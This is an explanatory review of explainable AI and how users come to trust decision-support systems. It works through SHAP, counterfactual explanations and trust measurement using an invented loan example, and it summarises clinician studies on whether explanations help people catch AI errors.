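# What explanations users need from AI in healthcare, banking, education and justice, and how they come to trust it

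## Explanations, trust and the studies that ask users about them

Hospitals, banks, schools and courts increasingly use AI in decision support systems, which predict an outcome or recommend an action but leave the decision to a person. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that produce explanations, meaning information for a person about why an AI system produced a result or how it works in general. Most XAI research is technical. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes a search of 18,254 XAI papers, of which 128 (0.7%) tested explanations with people. The true share may be a little higher, because the search relied on particular terms such as "user experiments".

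The people who receive AI results use them to make decisions with serious consequences. A nurse who gets a warning that a patient is deteriorating must decide quickly whether to call a doctor. Responding to a false alarm takes time from other patients, and ignoring a true one may let the patient die. A loan officer who overrides a low credit score risks a default, and one who follows it may turn away somebody who would have repaid. A teacher whose software marks an essay as probably machine-written risks letting cheating pass or accusing an honest student. A judge who reads that a defendant is likely to reoffend is deciding about that person's liberty. Each decision also affects someone (the patient, the applicant, the student, the defendant) who usually never sees the AI's result.

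Researchers disagree about what these users need, and five views recur. Some think users need the reasons behind each result, and the best support for this view comes from clinicians. Others think proof of accuracy matters more than any explanation. Researchers who study banking argue that users need reasons they can act on or pass on to a customer. Work with teachers and students suggests that people need output they can check for themselves. In criminal justice, some researchers are more pessimistic and argue that explanations cannot make people trust a system they reject.

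### One refused loan, explained five ways

"Explanation" covers several quite different things, which one invented example can show. A bank's model scores loan applicants on their income and missed payments. The average applicant earns £30,000, has 1 missed payment and scores 50. Each £1,000 of income adds 0.5 points, each missed payment takes off 10, and the bank approves scores of 40 or more. An applicant with an income of £26,000 and 3 missed payments scores 28, so the bank refuses the loan.

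| Kind of explanation | What the officer or the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Starting from the average score of 50: income −2, missed payments −20 |
| Counterfactual | With 1 missed payment the score would have been 48; with an income of £50,000 it would have been 40 |
| Rule | Anyone with 3 missed payments and an income below £50,000 fails |
| Similar past case | An earlier applicant with £27,000 and 3 missed payments scored 28.5 and was also refused |
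| Confidence range | The score is 28 and probably lies between 22 and 34 |

A feature attribution tells the reader how much each input pushed the result up or down. The method that researchers test most often is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It replaces a complicated model, for one prediction at a time, with a simple sum:

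g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if the corresponding input is known and 0 if it is not. The term φ₀ is the base value, the average prediction before anything is known about this applicant, and each further φ is the contribution of one of the M inputs. When all the inputs are known, the sum must equal the model's output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For the loan, the sum is 50 − 2 − 20 = 28. When a model is linear, as this one is, and its inputs are independent, each contribution is the input's weight times its distance from the average. Income contributes 0.5 × (26 − 30) = −2, and missed payments contribute −10 × (3 − 1) = −20.

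Most models that need explaining are not linear, so each input's contribution can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. Suppose the bank took off 6 extra points from anyone who had both a below-average income and an above-average number of missed payments. The applicant would score 22. If we start from the average applicant and change income first, income contributes −2 and missed payments −26. If we change missed payments first, they contribute −20 and income −8. SHAP averages over all the orders, so income gets −5 and missed payments −23, which splits the extra penalty equally. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. An absent input must contribute nothing, and an input's contribution must never fall when a change to the model makes that input count for more. The number of combinations of inputs doubles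 with every added input, so in practice software estimates the contributions.

These properties are attractive, but they don't guarantee that a reader will draw the right conclusion. The contributions depend on the average applicant. If the bank's customers earned £40,000 on average, the base value would be 55 and the contribution of the same applicant's income would be −7, although the score and the decision would not have changed. The applicant also can't learn from the attribution what would have been enough for approval. Missed payments account for nearly all of the low score, yet one fewer missed payment would only have raised it to 38, which is still a refusal.

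In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain values led to a score, and that different values would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. They proposed these explanations with European data protection law in mind, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the result next time. A bank can give a counterfactual explanation without revealing how its model works.

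There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from. An income of £30,000 with 2 missed payments would also have scored exactly 40. Whether that is a smaller change than the two in the table depends on how one weighs a missed payment against £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues leave that weighting open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one. They also note that some inputs are easier to change than others. Our applicant cannot undo a missed payment, and £50,000 is nearly double their present income, so the two simple counterfactuals, though true, are of little use to them this year.

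An explanation in the form of a rule covers a whole group of applicants at once. The rule is exact for this small model, but for a model with hundreds of inputs, a rule short enough to read will have exceptions. A similar past case lets the officer compare the applicant with somebody they may remember. It shows that the bank is consistent but gives little evidence that it is right, because a person who didn't get the loan never had the chance to repay it.

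A confidence range gives no reasons, but it helps the officer judge how much to rely on the number. A range of 22 to 34 lies wholly below the pass mark, while one of 14 to 42 would be a good reason to look more closely. There are several ways to produce a range. For example, in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) showed Danish psychologists a system that ran each patient's answers through the model 100 times, switched off a random 5% of the model on each run, and displayed the spread of the results.

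Any of these explanations can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually did, or merely plausible. A letter that gave low income as the reason for the refusal would sound reasonable to most applicants, but it would mislead them, since income accounts for 2 of the 22 points they lost. Anyone can check this by hand because the example has only two inputs, but the user of a real system cannot.

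### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the interest in explanation comes from the hope that it will produce trust. The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to what somebody else does. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk even if they can't monitor whether it happens. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so predictability and cooperation alone do not amount to trust. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no one trusts them with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful boss would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a loan officer who follows the score because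 the bank requires it has not shown any trust in it.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as accepting or overriding a recommendation. It can differ from trust because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is slightly closer to behaviour than Lee and See's "attitude", but neither definition includes behaviour itself. For most purposes, one can combine them by defining trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system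 when something is at risk and the outcome is uncertain.

A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for a given task. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model by Mayer and colleagues in which people judge another person's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies to software fairly easily. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, point out that benevolence and integrity fit poorly, since a program has neither goodwill nor principles. There is also some evidence that users don't separate the two. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people's ratings of an AI's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers stopped treating them as separate.

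Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Lee and See give examples of both overtrust and undertrust. Pilots who overtrusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automatic controls, rejecting them and losing their benefits. Lee and See add that well-calibrated trust also distinguishes between levels of performance and between situations. Trust has low resolution if it barely changes when a system gets much worse. It has high specificity if, for example, a loan officer trusts a credit score for salaried applicants but distrusts it for the self-employed. Such trust may well be better placed than any overall level of trust could be.

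Trust calibration is hard to measure because it requires comparing a user's subjective trust with a system's recorded accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compares lay users' ratings of a skin cancer detection system with the system's measured performance. But a rating of 5 out of 7 and an accuracy of 80% have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether any one person trusts the system too much. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the field.

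Reliance is easier to score than trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored it case by case, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of right advice as under-reliance. An overall rate of agreement would not separate these errors from correct decisions. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an officer accepts every recommendation, the officer will be right 90 times but will catch none of the 10 errors. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so it is unclear how far their results apply to clinicians or judges.

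People can also rely heavily on something they say they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but were too embarrassed to ask them for help. The students doubted AI chatbots but used them constantly. One knew that the AI made mistakes but could check it in private, "so I use it way more than I probably should". The sample is narrow, but the finding shows why usage figures can't be treated as a measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise studies that do this by counting accepted suggestions from coding assistants.

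### Two sources of trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways an AI system might come to deserve trust, using a doctor as the example. Patients may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, because the reasoning looks right. The paper calls this intrinsic trust. Patients may also trust a doctor who offers no reasons but has a long history of correct diagnoses, which it calls extrinsic trust.

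Intrinsic trust requires that the user understands how the model actually reached its result, and that this reasoning matches the user's existing idea of good reasoning. A loan officer who sees that missed payments counted against the applicant far more than income did, and who knows from experience that missed payments predict trouble, has grounds for intrinsic trust. A layperson with no idea what should matter cannot gain it, however simple the model is. The user's prior beliefs may also be wrong, and an officer who is mistaken about who repays will find a model with the same mistake convincing.

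Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in a test of the system. It can come from an expert who vouches for the system, from results in actual use, or from a set of test cases with known answers. All three kinds of evidence must be based on cases like those the user will face. For example, a system's record with salaried loan applicants is weak evidence of how it will perform with self-employed ones, and the loan officer may have no way to find out which group the bank's evidence covers.

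One of the paper's examples combines the two routes. A model does no better than a coin toss overall, but an explanation shows that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. The model's performance has not changed, but the user can now tell when to depend on it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither a table of SHAP values nor an overall accuracy figure automatically meets this demanding standard.

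They also propose a test of whether trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. An experimenter measures people's trust, secretly makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. If it doesn't change, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. The test doesn't require measuring trust and trustworthiness in the same units, because it only looks at change. But the experimenter must control the system, and few hospitals or courts would allow that with real cases.

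Some people want AI to give reasons for each result, and others want proof that it is accurate. They disagree largely about which of these a given user can rely on when deciding whether to trust it. Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking users.

### How the interviews work

Researchers can check whether software has calculated a SHAP value correctly without involving users, but that check doesn't show whether the value helps anyone. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that the success of an explanation depends on the user and the context as well as on the model. Studies that ask users about explanations usually rely on semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher follows a list of topics but also pursues whatever the participant raises.

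In the study by Kelly and colleagues, for example, five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic each spent about an hour alone with one researcher. The clinic treats depression, panic disorder and phobias, and the AI model being studied predicts which treatment suits a new patient. The psychologists first talked about their attitudes to AI. Then they used a prototype to work through invented patient records, asking for predictions, looking at the explanations and saying aloud what they were thinking. Thinking aloud captures reactions as they occur, such as confusion over a chart, which people tend to forget or describe more neatly afterwards. The last part of the hour dealt directly with trust and explainability.

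Some projects use co-design, in which users and developers sketch and revise the explanations together. This can produce ideas that no interviewer would have thought to ask about. But people who helped make a design are poor judges of whether outsiders will understand it.

Researchers then code the transcripts of the recordings by labelling passages ("fear of judgement", "wants to see accuracy") and grouping the labels into themes. Pal and colleagues had two people code every transcript separately, compare their labels and settle the differences, and they deliberately looked for participants who contradicted the general pattern. Kelly and colleagues also used two analysts, one with a background in AI and one in psychology, but did not seek agreement between them. Their method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the analyst's viewpoint as part of the interpretation. Both methods are respectable,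 but readers depend more on the quotations in a reflexive analysis to judge whether a theme is really there.

Researchers often justify ending their interviews by citing saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. They also often use member checking, which means asking participants whether they recognise the findings. Kelly and colleagues did no member checking, and they write only that saturation "appeared to be reached". They support their sample of five partly with usability research, in which five participants typically reveal about 80% of an interface's problems. That result seems unlikely to carry over to studies of trust, because a confusing button trips up most people who use it, whereas reasons for distrust may differ between clinicians.

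### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are most useful when they reveal reasons, details of working life and needs that the designers had not foreseen. The Danish psychologists trusted the model only for screening before a patient interview, a low-risk stage of the work, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. A designer would not have learned about either condition by measuring only the model's accuracy.

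Studies this small are a poor guide to how common a view is. In one, four of the five psychologists had already experimented with generative AI in their private lives. Even if the five had been drawn at random from the whole profession, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under a third to nearly everyone. But they were colleagues on one nine-person team, so the study is good evidence about that team and a source of hypotheses about other clinics.

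The wording of questions also matters. The interview guide asked whether data on the AI's past accuracy would increase the psychologist's trust, and few people seem likely to say no. The participants' wish for such data is therefore weaker evidence than an unprompted remark.

The most serious limit is that the participants were not working under real pressure. The patients were invented, so a wrong prediction could harm no one. Jacovi and colleagues argue that where the user has nothing at risk there is no trust to measure, and that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Choosing a psychiatric treatment is not trivial, and experienced clinicians can probably imagine the stakes better than most people. But a psychologist who says they would always read the explanation is stating an intention, and may act differently on a day with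 a long waiting list.

### Why trust questionnaires need validation

Questionnaires reach far more people, but a set of rating questions produces a score even if it doesn't measure what it is meant to. Researchers validate the questions to check whether they do. They typically give them to one group and use factor analysis, which looks for questions that people answer alike, to see how many separate attitudes are involved. They then test that structure on a new group. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used 455 people for the first step and 479 for the second. Interviews can also help researchers write the questions. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) added 12 interviews and two focus groups to 63 questions from older scales to find what those scales had missed.

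Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite estimates that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire and that more than half alter the original wording, often by replacing "system" with "AI". Few test the altered version again. Scharowski and colleagues examined the most popular scale, a set of twelve questions designed for automation over twenty years ago that yields one trust score. Each of 1,485 Americans watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system performed well and the other failed. A faulty chatbot might insist that the sky is brown, and a faulty car might not slow for a pedestrian.

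The scale distinguished the two chatbots. On the trust questions, which run from 1 to 7, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00. But a single score fit the data less well than separate scores for trust and distrust. On one standard index of fit, for which the study set a minimum of 0.95, the single-score version reached 0.887 and the two-score version 0.952. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original work, so they were related but not exact opposites.

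The case for two scores is good but not conclusive. The two-score version also missed the study's own target on another index, at 0.103 against a limit of 0.06. And Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply answer negative questions differently, since all the distrust questions are worded negatively. Still, a single total could hide a difference that matters in practice. An officer who strongly trusts the credit score for salaried applicants and strongly distrusts it for the self-employed could get the same middling total as a new recruit who has no opinion yet, even though the recruit needs information and the officer may already be well calibrated.

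According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated a shorter, three-question scale. Its scores changed when they changed a system's trustworthiness, and predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Questions about explanation satisfaction, meaning how good, sufficient and useful a person finds an explanation, need the same scrutiny. Scharowski and colleagues urge researchers to check the satisfaction scale's quality in each new setting before interpreting the answers. If the sample is too small for that, they recommend sharing the data so that others can pool it. Researchers who study professionals will usually have to share their data because their samples are small. The entire screening team at the Danish clinic would have provided nine responses, while Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 per group in their own validation.

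## The view that users need the reasons behind each result: clinicians

The case that users need reasons for each result is strongest in medicine. Suppose software on a hospital ward warns a nurse that a patient is deteriorating, and the nurse knows he has just walked back from physiotherapy. If the main reason for the warning is a fast heart rate, the walk probably explains it, and she can check him again in ten minutes. If the main reason is that his blood pressure has been falling for six hours, the walk doesn't explain it, and she should call a doctor. She needs the reason to choose between these responses, because the risk score could be 80% in both cases.

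Defenders of this view argue that clinicians answer for what happens to the patient, so they must be able to defend a decision to follow or override the software. Clinicians also have information about the patient that the model lacks. And they have to act before anyone knows whether the prediction was right, so they need other ways to catch an error. They can compare the system's reasons with their own, and they can often examine the patient again or order another test. But examinations and tests take time, and *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) points out that confirmatory tests are often scarce in low- and middle-income countries, which makes the reasons more important there.

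### Early interviews

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed 10 intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care group to imagine an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them, and the emergency group to imagine a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to see which inputs had driven the result so they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to be able to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not expect the model to be right every time, and would accept weak performance if they knew why.

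In both scenarios, the model disagreed with the clinician, so the interviews could not show whether people want reasons when they already agree with the result. Most participants also knew more about machine learning than a typical doctor does.

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as the reasoning in each case, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths, its limitations and its designers' aims before they started. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they seek a second opinion. If a colleague tends to grade tumours severely, for example, a pathologist can allow for that.

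In a related project, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave pathologists a tool that found similar images from past patients and let them adjust what counted as similar. The pathologists also used these controls, on their own initiative, to test the algorithm and to tell its errors from their own. This is early evidence that experts check a system against their own reasoning if they have the means.

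### Which reasons clinicians look for, and when

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested a prototype for HIV care with 16 staff at a clinic in South Carolina between March and September 2025. Four were physicians, and the others included nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, which means that treatment no longer keeps the virus down. It explained each prediction using LIME, a method that, like SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a single prediction. Each participant thought aloud while working through three cases (one each at low, medium and high risk), filled in a survey and gave an interview.

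The prototype was a static mock-up. The researchers had filled in the risk levels beforehand and told participants not to treat them as real predictions, so nobody could catch a real error by the model.

Participants looked first for the two laboratory results they use every day, the amount of virus in the blood and the CD4 immune cell count. They also wanted the system to consider housing, money and family support, which they regard as strong predictors of whether someone will keep taking the medicine. The researchers' data included little of this information.

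This gap shows why reasons matter to a clinician who has information the model may lack. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 60%, and the clinician knows that the patient has just lost their home. If the model has already included the loss, raising the estimate would count it twice. If the model used only laboratory results, the clinician should raise the estimate. The score alone doesn't show which is true. A fixed list of the model's inputs often would, so this argument supports explaining the model in general as much as explaining each result. Reasons for the individual case are still useful when the records may be out of date. One participant wanted to know when the clinic had recorded a patient's drug use, since staff don't ask about such things at every visit.

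The clinicians did not want to rely on the system straight away. One, who described themselves as "inherently distrustful of AI", was willing to try it alongside their normal practice if they could see enough of how it worked and it proved helpful. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians' trust grows through this kind of gradual use. If so, people who ask for reasons also want a track record, which is the source of what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust.

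Wu and colleagues also write that participants mostly sought explanations when a prediction differed from their own judgement. They give no count, and their direct evidence is a quotation from one clinician, who would look at the explanation if they disagreed with a high-risk rating, but probably not if the rating matched their own judgement. The pattern is still plausible. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar pattern among senior staff in Australian intensive care units. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, cites two studies in which explanations mattered more when the AI and the clinician differed. It remains unclear how often clinicians skip the explanation when they agree with the AI.

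In the survey, the HIV staff gave the prototype 4.33 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.96 for trust. Its explanations and the quality of its support scored lower, at 3.83, and opinions on these varied the most. This may be partly because the screen showed LIME's raw output, including variable names from the database.

### Trust and the severity of illness

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mainly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. Of the 57, 45 (79%, 95% confidence interval 67% to 88%) agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. Only 27 (47%, interval 35% to 60%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

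The researchers take the gap between 79% and 47% as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The gap seems to be weak evidence for this, since the two questions concern different things. Someone may well think both that AI is often unreliable and that understanding it would help. The 79% also doesn't show that explanations would make trust better calibrated, because an explanation can raise trust even in a bad system.

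For a stable patient on a ward, 75% of the clinicians (interval 63% to 85%) said they would trust an AI recommendation, compared with 44% (interval 32% to 57%) for a critically ill patient in intensive care. This fits the argument from responsibility, as clinicians seem to want more say when a mistake would do more harm. One emergency physician described the attitude as "trust, but verify".

In the interviews, 10 of the 11 clinicians preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a change of intravenous fluid over one that made the change automatically and let them cancel it. Seven preferred an alert with a fuller rationale and a link to the supporting study. Such a link explains why the treatment works but not why the model picked this patient, and clinicians who ask for "the reasons" may mean either.

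All of this evidence comes from volunteers at one centre viewing mock-ups. Each pair of alerts also differed in several ways, and some of the researchers work on the trial that supplied the alerts.

### From the alert to the conversation with the patient

When an alert arrives, clinicians have little time to read. They ask for the few inputs that mattered most and some measure of certainty. The clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues suggested that the system should stay silent unless it was very certain, because frequent alarms wear staff out. They did not find examples of similar patients useful in intensive care, because they would have had to study them. One nurse in Atlanta wanted a short message with studies to open later. Some clinicians would go without reasons at this point. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025),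 an interview study about software that reads heart traces, most clinicians did not particularly want to understand the algorithm if it was highly accurate, and some noted that emergencies leave no time to do so.

Clinicians at the bedside have to work out what is wrong and what to do. They ask for the patient's history and for trends, since a single reading can't show that a patient is getting worse. The HIV staff wanted the charts to show dates instead of visit numbers. Above all, clinicians want to know the next step. One said "I need something to intervene on" and complained that the risk score was of little use because the viral load already showed who was at risk.

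The same clinician imagined a breakdown in which homelessness accounted for 15 points of a 67% risk, so that a social worker could look for housing. Neither LIME nor SHAP can support that plan by itself, though the explanation may look like a guide to treatment. A contribution of 15 points means that the information about homelessness raised the prediction by that much, but housing the patient might not lower the risk by 15 points, because homelessness may partly stand in for something else, such as untreated depression. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) similarly argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention takes a counterfactual explanation or an account of the mechanism.

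There is less evidence about handover. The Toronto clinicians wanted to justify their decisions to colleagues, and *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) argues that triage nurses may need to justify accepting or overriding a recommendation. A doctor who takes over a patient would presumably want to know what set off the alert, what the last shift checked and why they followed or rejected the advice. But this is an inference from what clinicians want in general, and the interviewers observed no handovers.

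The HIV staff wanted pictures to show patients. One wanted a graph of how a patient's viral load rises when they stop taking their medicine, though this would explain the illness rather than the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends telling patients in plain language what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. It also advises keeping the algorithm's estimate separate from the clinician's recommendation, so that patients can tell which is which.

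### When the clinician and the AI make the same mistake

Comparing reasons should work best when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong. If both are wrong, the comparison may just make the clinician more confident. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) defend explanations in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, but they accept this limit. They argue that reasons help to resolve disagreements caused by systematic errors, such as bias in the model, but that random errors will probably go unnoticed when the AI and the physician agree.

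In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) analysed the decisions of 109 clinicians telling melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians first made their diagnoses alone, and at least two weeks later saw the same images with an AI's diagnosis and its explanation. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Final diagnosis wrong |
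|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 160 (45%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 131 (87%) |

Overall, the clinicians improved from 66% correct to 73%. But when both they and the AI were wrong, the clinicians nearly always stayed wrong. When only the AI was wrong, which is where comparing reasons ought to help most, they gave up a correct diagnosis in 44% of cases. The table can't show how much the explanations contributed to these mistakes, but Wies and colleagues do compare results with and without explanations for the cases in which only the AI was right. In those cases, clinicians ended up wrong 170 times when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone and 160 times when they also saw the explanation, a small improvement.

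Results in lung cancer are no more encouraging. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked 20 physicians to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's disease, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP explanations. Accuracy over 200 assessments rose from 57% to 65%. The physicians adopted 74.5% of the correct suggestions, but the lung cancer specialists also followed 72.2% of the wrong ones, and the non-specialists 63.6%. If the explanations had exposed the model's errors, the physicians would probably have followed far fewer of the wrong suggestions. This was a hard test, because physicians who are right 57% of the time have little sound reasoning of their own to compare with the model's. The study also had no group that saw the predictions without explanations.

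An AI's agreement alone seems to reassure people. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own mistaken one. Time pressure weakened this tendency, though it made them rely on the AI more overall. Agreement generally made them more confident. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment shows only the effect of a prediction that agrees with the user's own.

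Explanations may add to the effect that an AI tool's advice has on how quickly clinicians decide. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2023) found that its 23 participants decided faster when a tool agreed with them, and faster still when it also gave an explanation. When the tool contradicted them, the explanation made them think for longer. The cases with explanations always came second, so practice could account for some of the extra speed, but it probably doesn't account for the longer thinking.

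### The defenders' reply

Defenders of this view can answer that a prediction without an explanation would reassure a mistaken clinician just as much and give them nothing to check. An explanation may show that the model and the clinician reached the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, in which case their agreement may be worth little. Suppose a clinician thinks an HIV patient is at low risk because the last viral load was undetectable. The model also predicts low risk, but its explanation shows that it relied on a test from two years ago. The clinician now knows that the prediction does not confirm their judgement, and may look at the patient again.

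There is a little evidence that explanations can help people correct mistakes they share with the AI. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) tested people without medical training on radiology reports. On tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, their judgements shifted towards the right answer after they saw the explanation for the AI's mistake. Clinicians may react differently, since they have firmer opinions to defend. In the melanoma study, they corrected only 19 of the 150 mistakes they shared with the AI.

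The reply also assumes that clinicians read the explanation when they agree with the result. The clinician in the HIV study probably wouldn't, and if that habit is common, clinicians will skip explanations when they and the AI could be making the same mistake. Designers could display the main reasons every time, or ask clinicians to record their own reasons before seeing the AI's. Either would take time and go against the preference for short, optional messages. Darla and colleagues similarly warn that the alert designs clinicians like best may not work best.

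Another argument for this view would hold even if explanations never prevented an error. Mattioli and Pelillo say that trust in medicine has to be justified, and that a clinician who can't see why a system reached its result lacks the justification that their responsibility to the patient requires. But the argument applies only to faithful explanations, and Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but unfaithful ones can create misplaced confidence. A doctor who defends a decision with reasons the model never used has not justified relying on the model, and has no practical way to discover this at the bedside.

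## The view that proof of accuracy matters more than explanation

Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain, such as paracetamol, metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery for obesity, because there is good evidence that they help. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and name the philosopher Alex John London as the leading defender of the view that accuracy matters more. London argues that medicine's theories about causes are often uncertain and that careful tests of what works tend to be more reliable. On this view, a doctor can be justified in following a system that has proved accurate without knowing how it reached a result.

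Explanations can also do harm. Suppose software wrongly rates a patient as low risk and lists normal blood pressure and a steady heart rate as the reasons. Both facts are true and sound reassuring, so a nurse with a vague worry about the patient may dismiss it. A score alone might have persuaded her less. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust in untrustworthy models.

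Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus among the 34 publications and no trend towards one over six years. They mostly agree with London, but accept that an unexplainable system should not make decisions on its own.

### The comparison with drugs

Critics of the comparison between models and drugs say that evidence about a drug carries over to new places better than evidence about a model. A model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen quote the case of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the data and the development process, and that a model with sensible-looking explanations can fail too. That seems right, since no explanation would have fixed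 the lighting. But if one good trial proves less about a model than about a drug, a hospital that puts accuracy first needs evidence that the model is accurate there.

Critics also point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her own reasons for choosing it, even if she doesn't know how it works. If few people of her patient's age took part in the trials, she can decide against it. She can't do the same with software if she doesn't know which facts about the patient it used. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare the patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the people in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity if the developer publishes the figures, but less well for a patient who is unusual in a way the figures don't cover.

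Testing AI the way drugs are tested would also require more than measuring accuracy. Drug trials often measure what happens to patients, while an accuracy test measures only whether predictions are right. According to one paper in the review, accurate predictions don't necessarily improve health, because people respond to software differently from how they respond to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. For example, the physicians who tried the lung cancer model rejected about a quarter of its correct suggestions. An equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors did not.

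### Arguments about cost, bias and consent

Defenders of accuracy often add that explanation has a price, and Blackman and Veerapen give a mathematical version of this argument. If A is the set of all algorithms that could do a task, and E is the subset that people can understand, then

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in A

Requiring explainability can therefore never raise the best achievable accuracy, and may lower it. The inequality is true, but it is little help to a hospital choosing a product, because nobody knows how to find the best algorithm, with or without that requirement. One reply, drawing on the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that many complex models score well only by fitting peculiarities of the benchmark data, so a simpler model may perform better in practice. The inequality also does not apply to methods such as SHAP, which describe a finished model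 without changing its predictions. The drawback of these methods is that the explanation can be wrong as well as the prediction.

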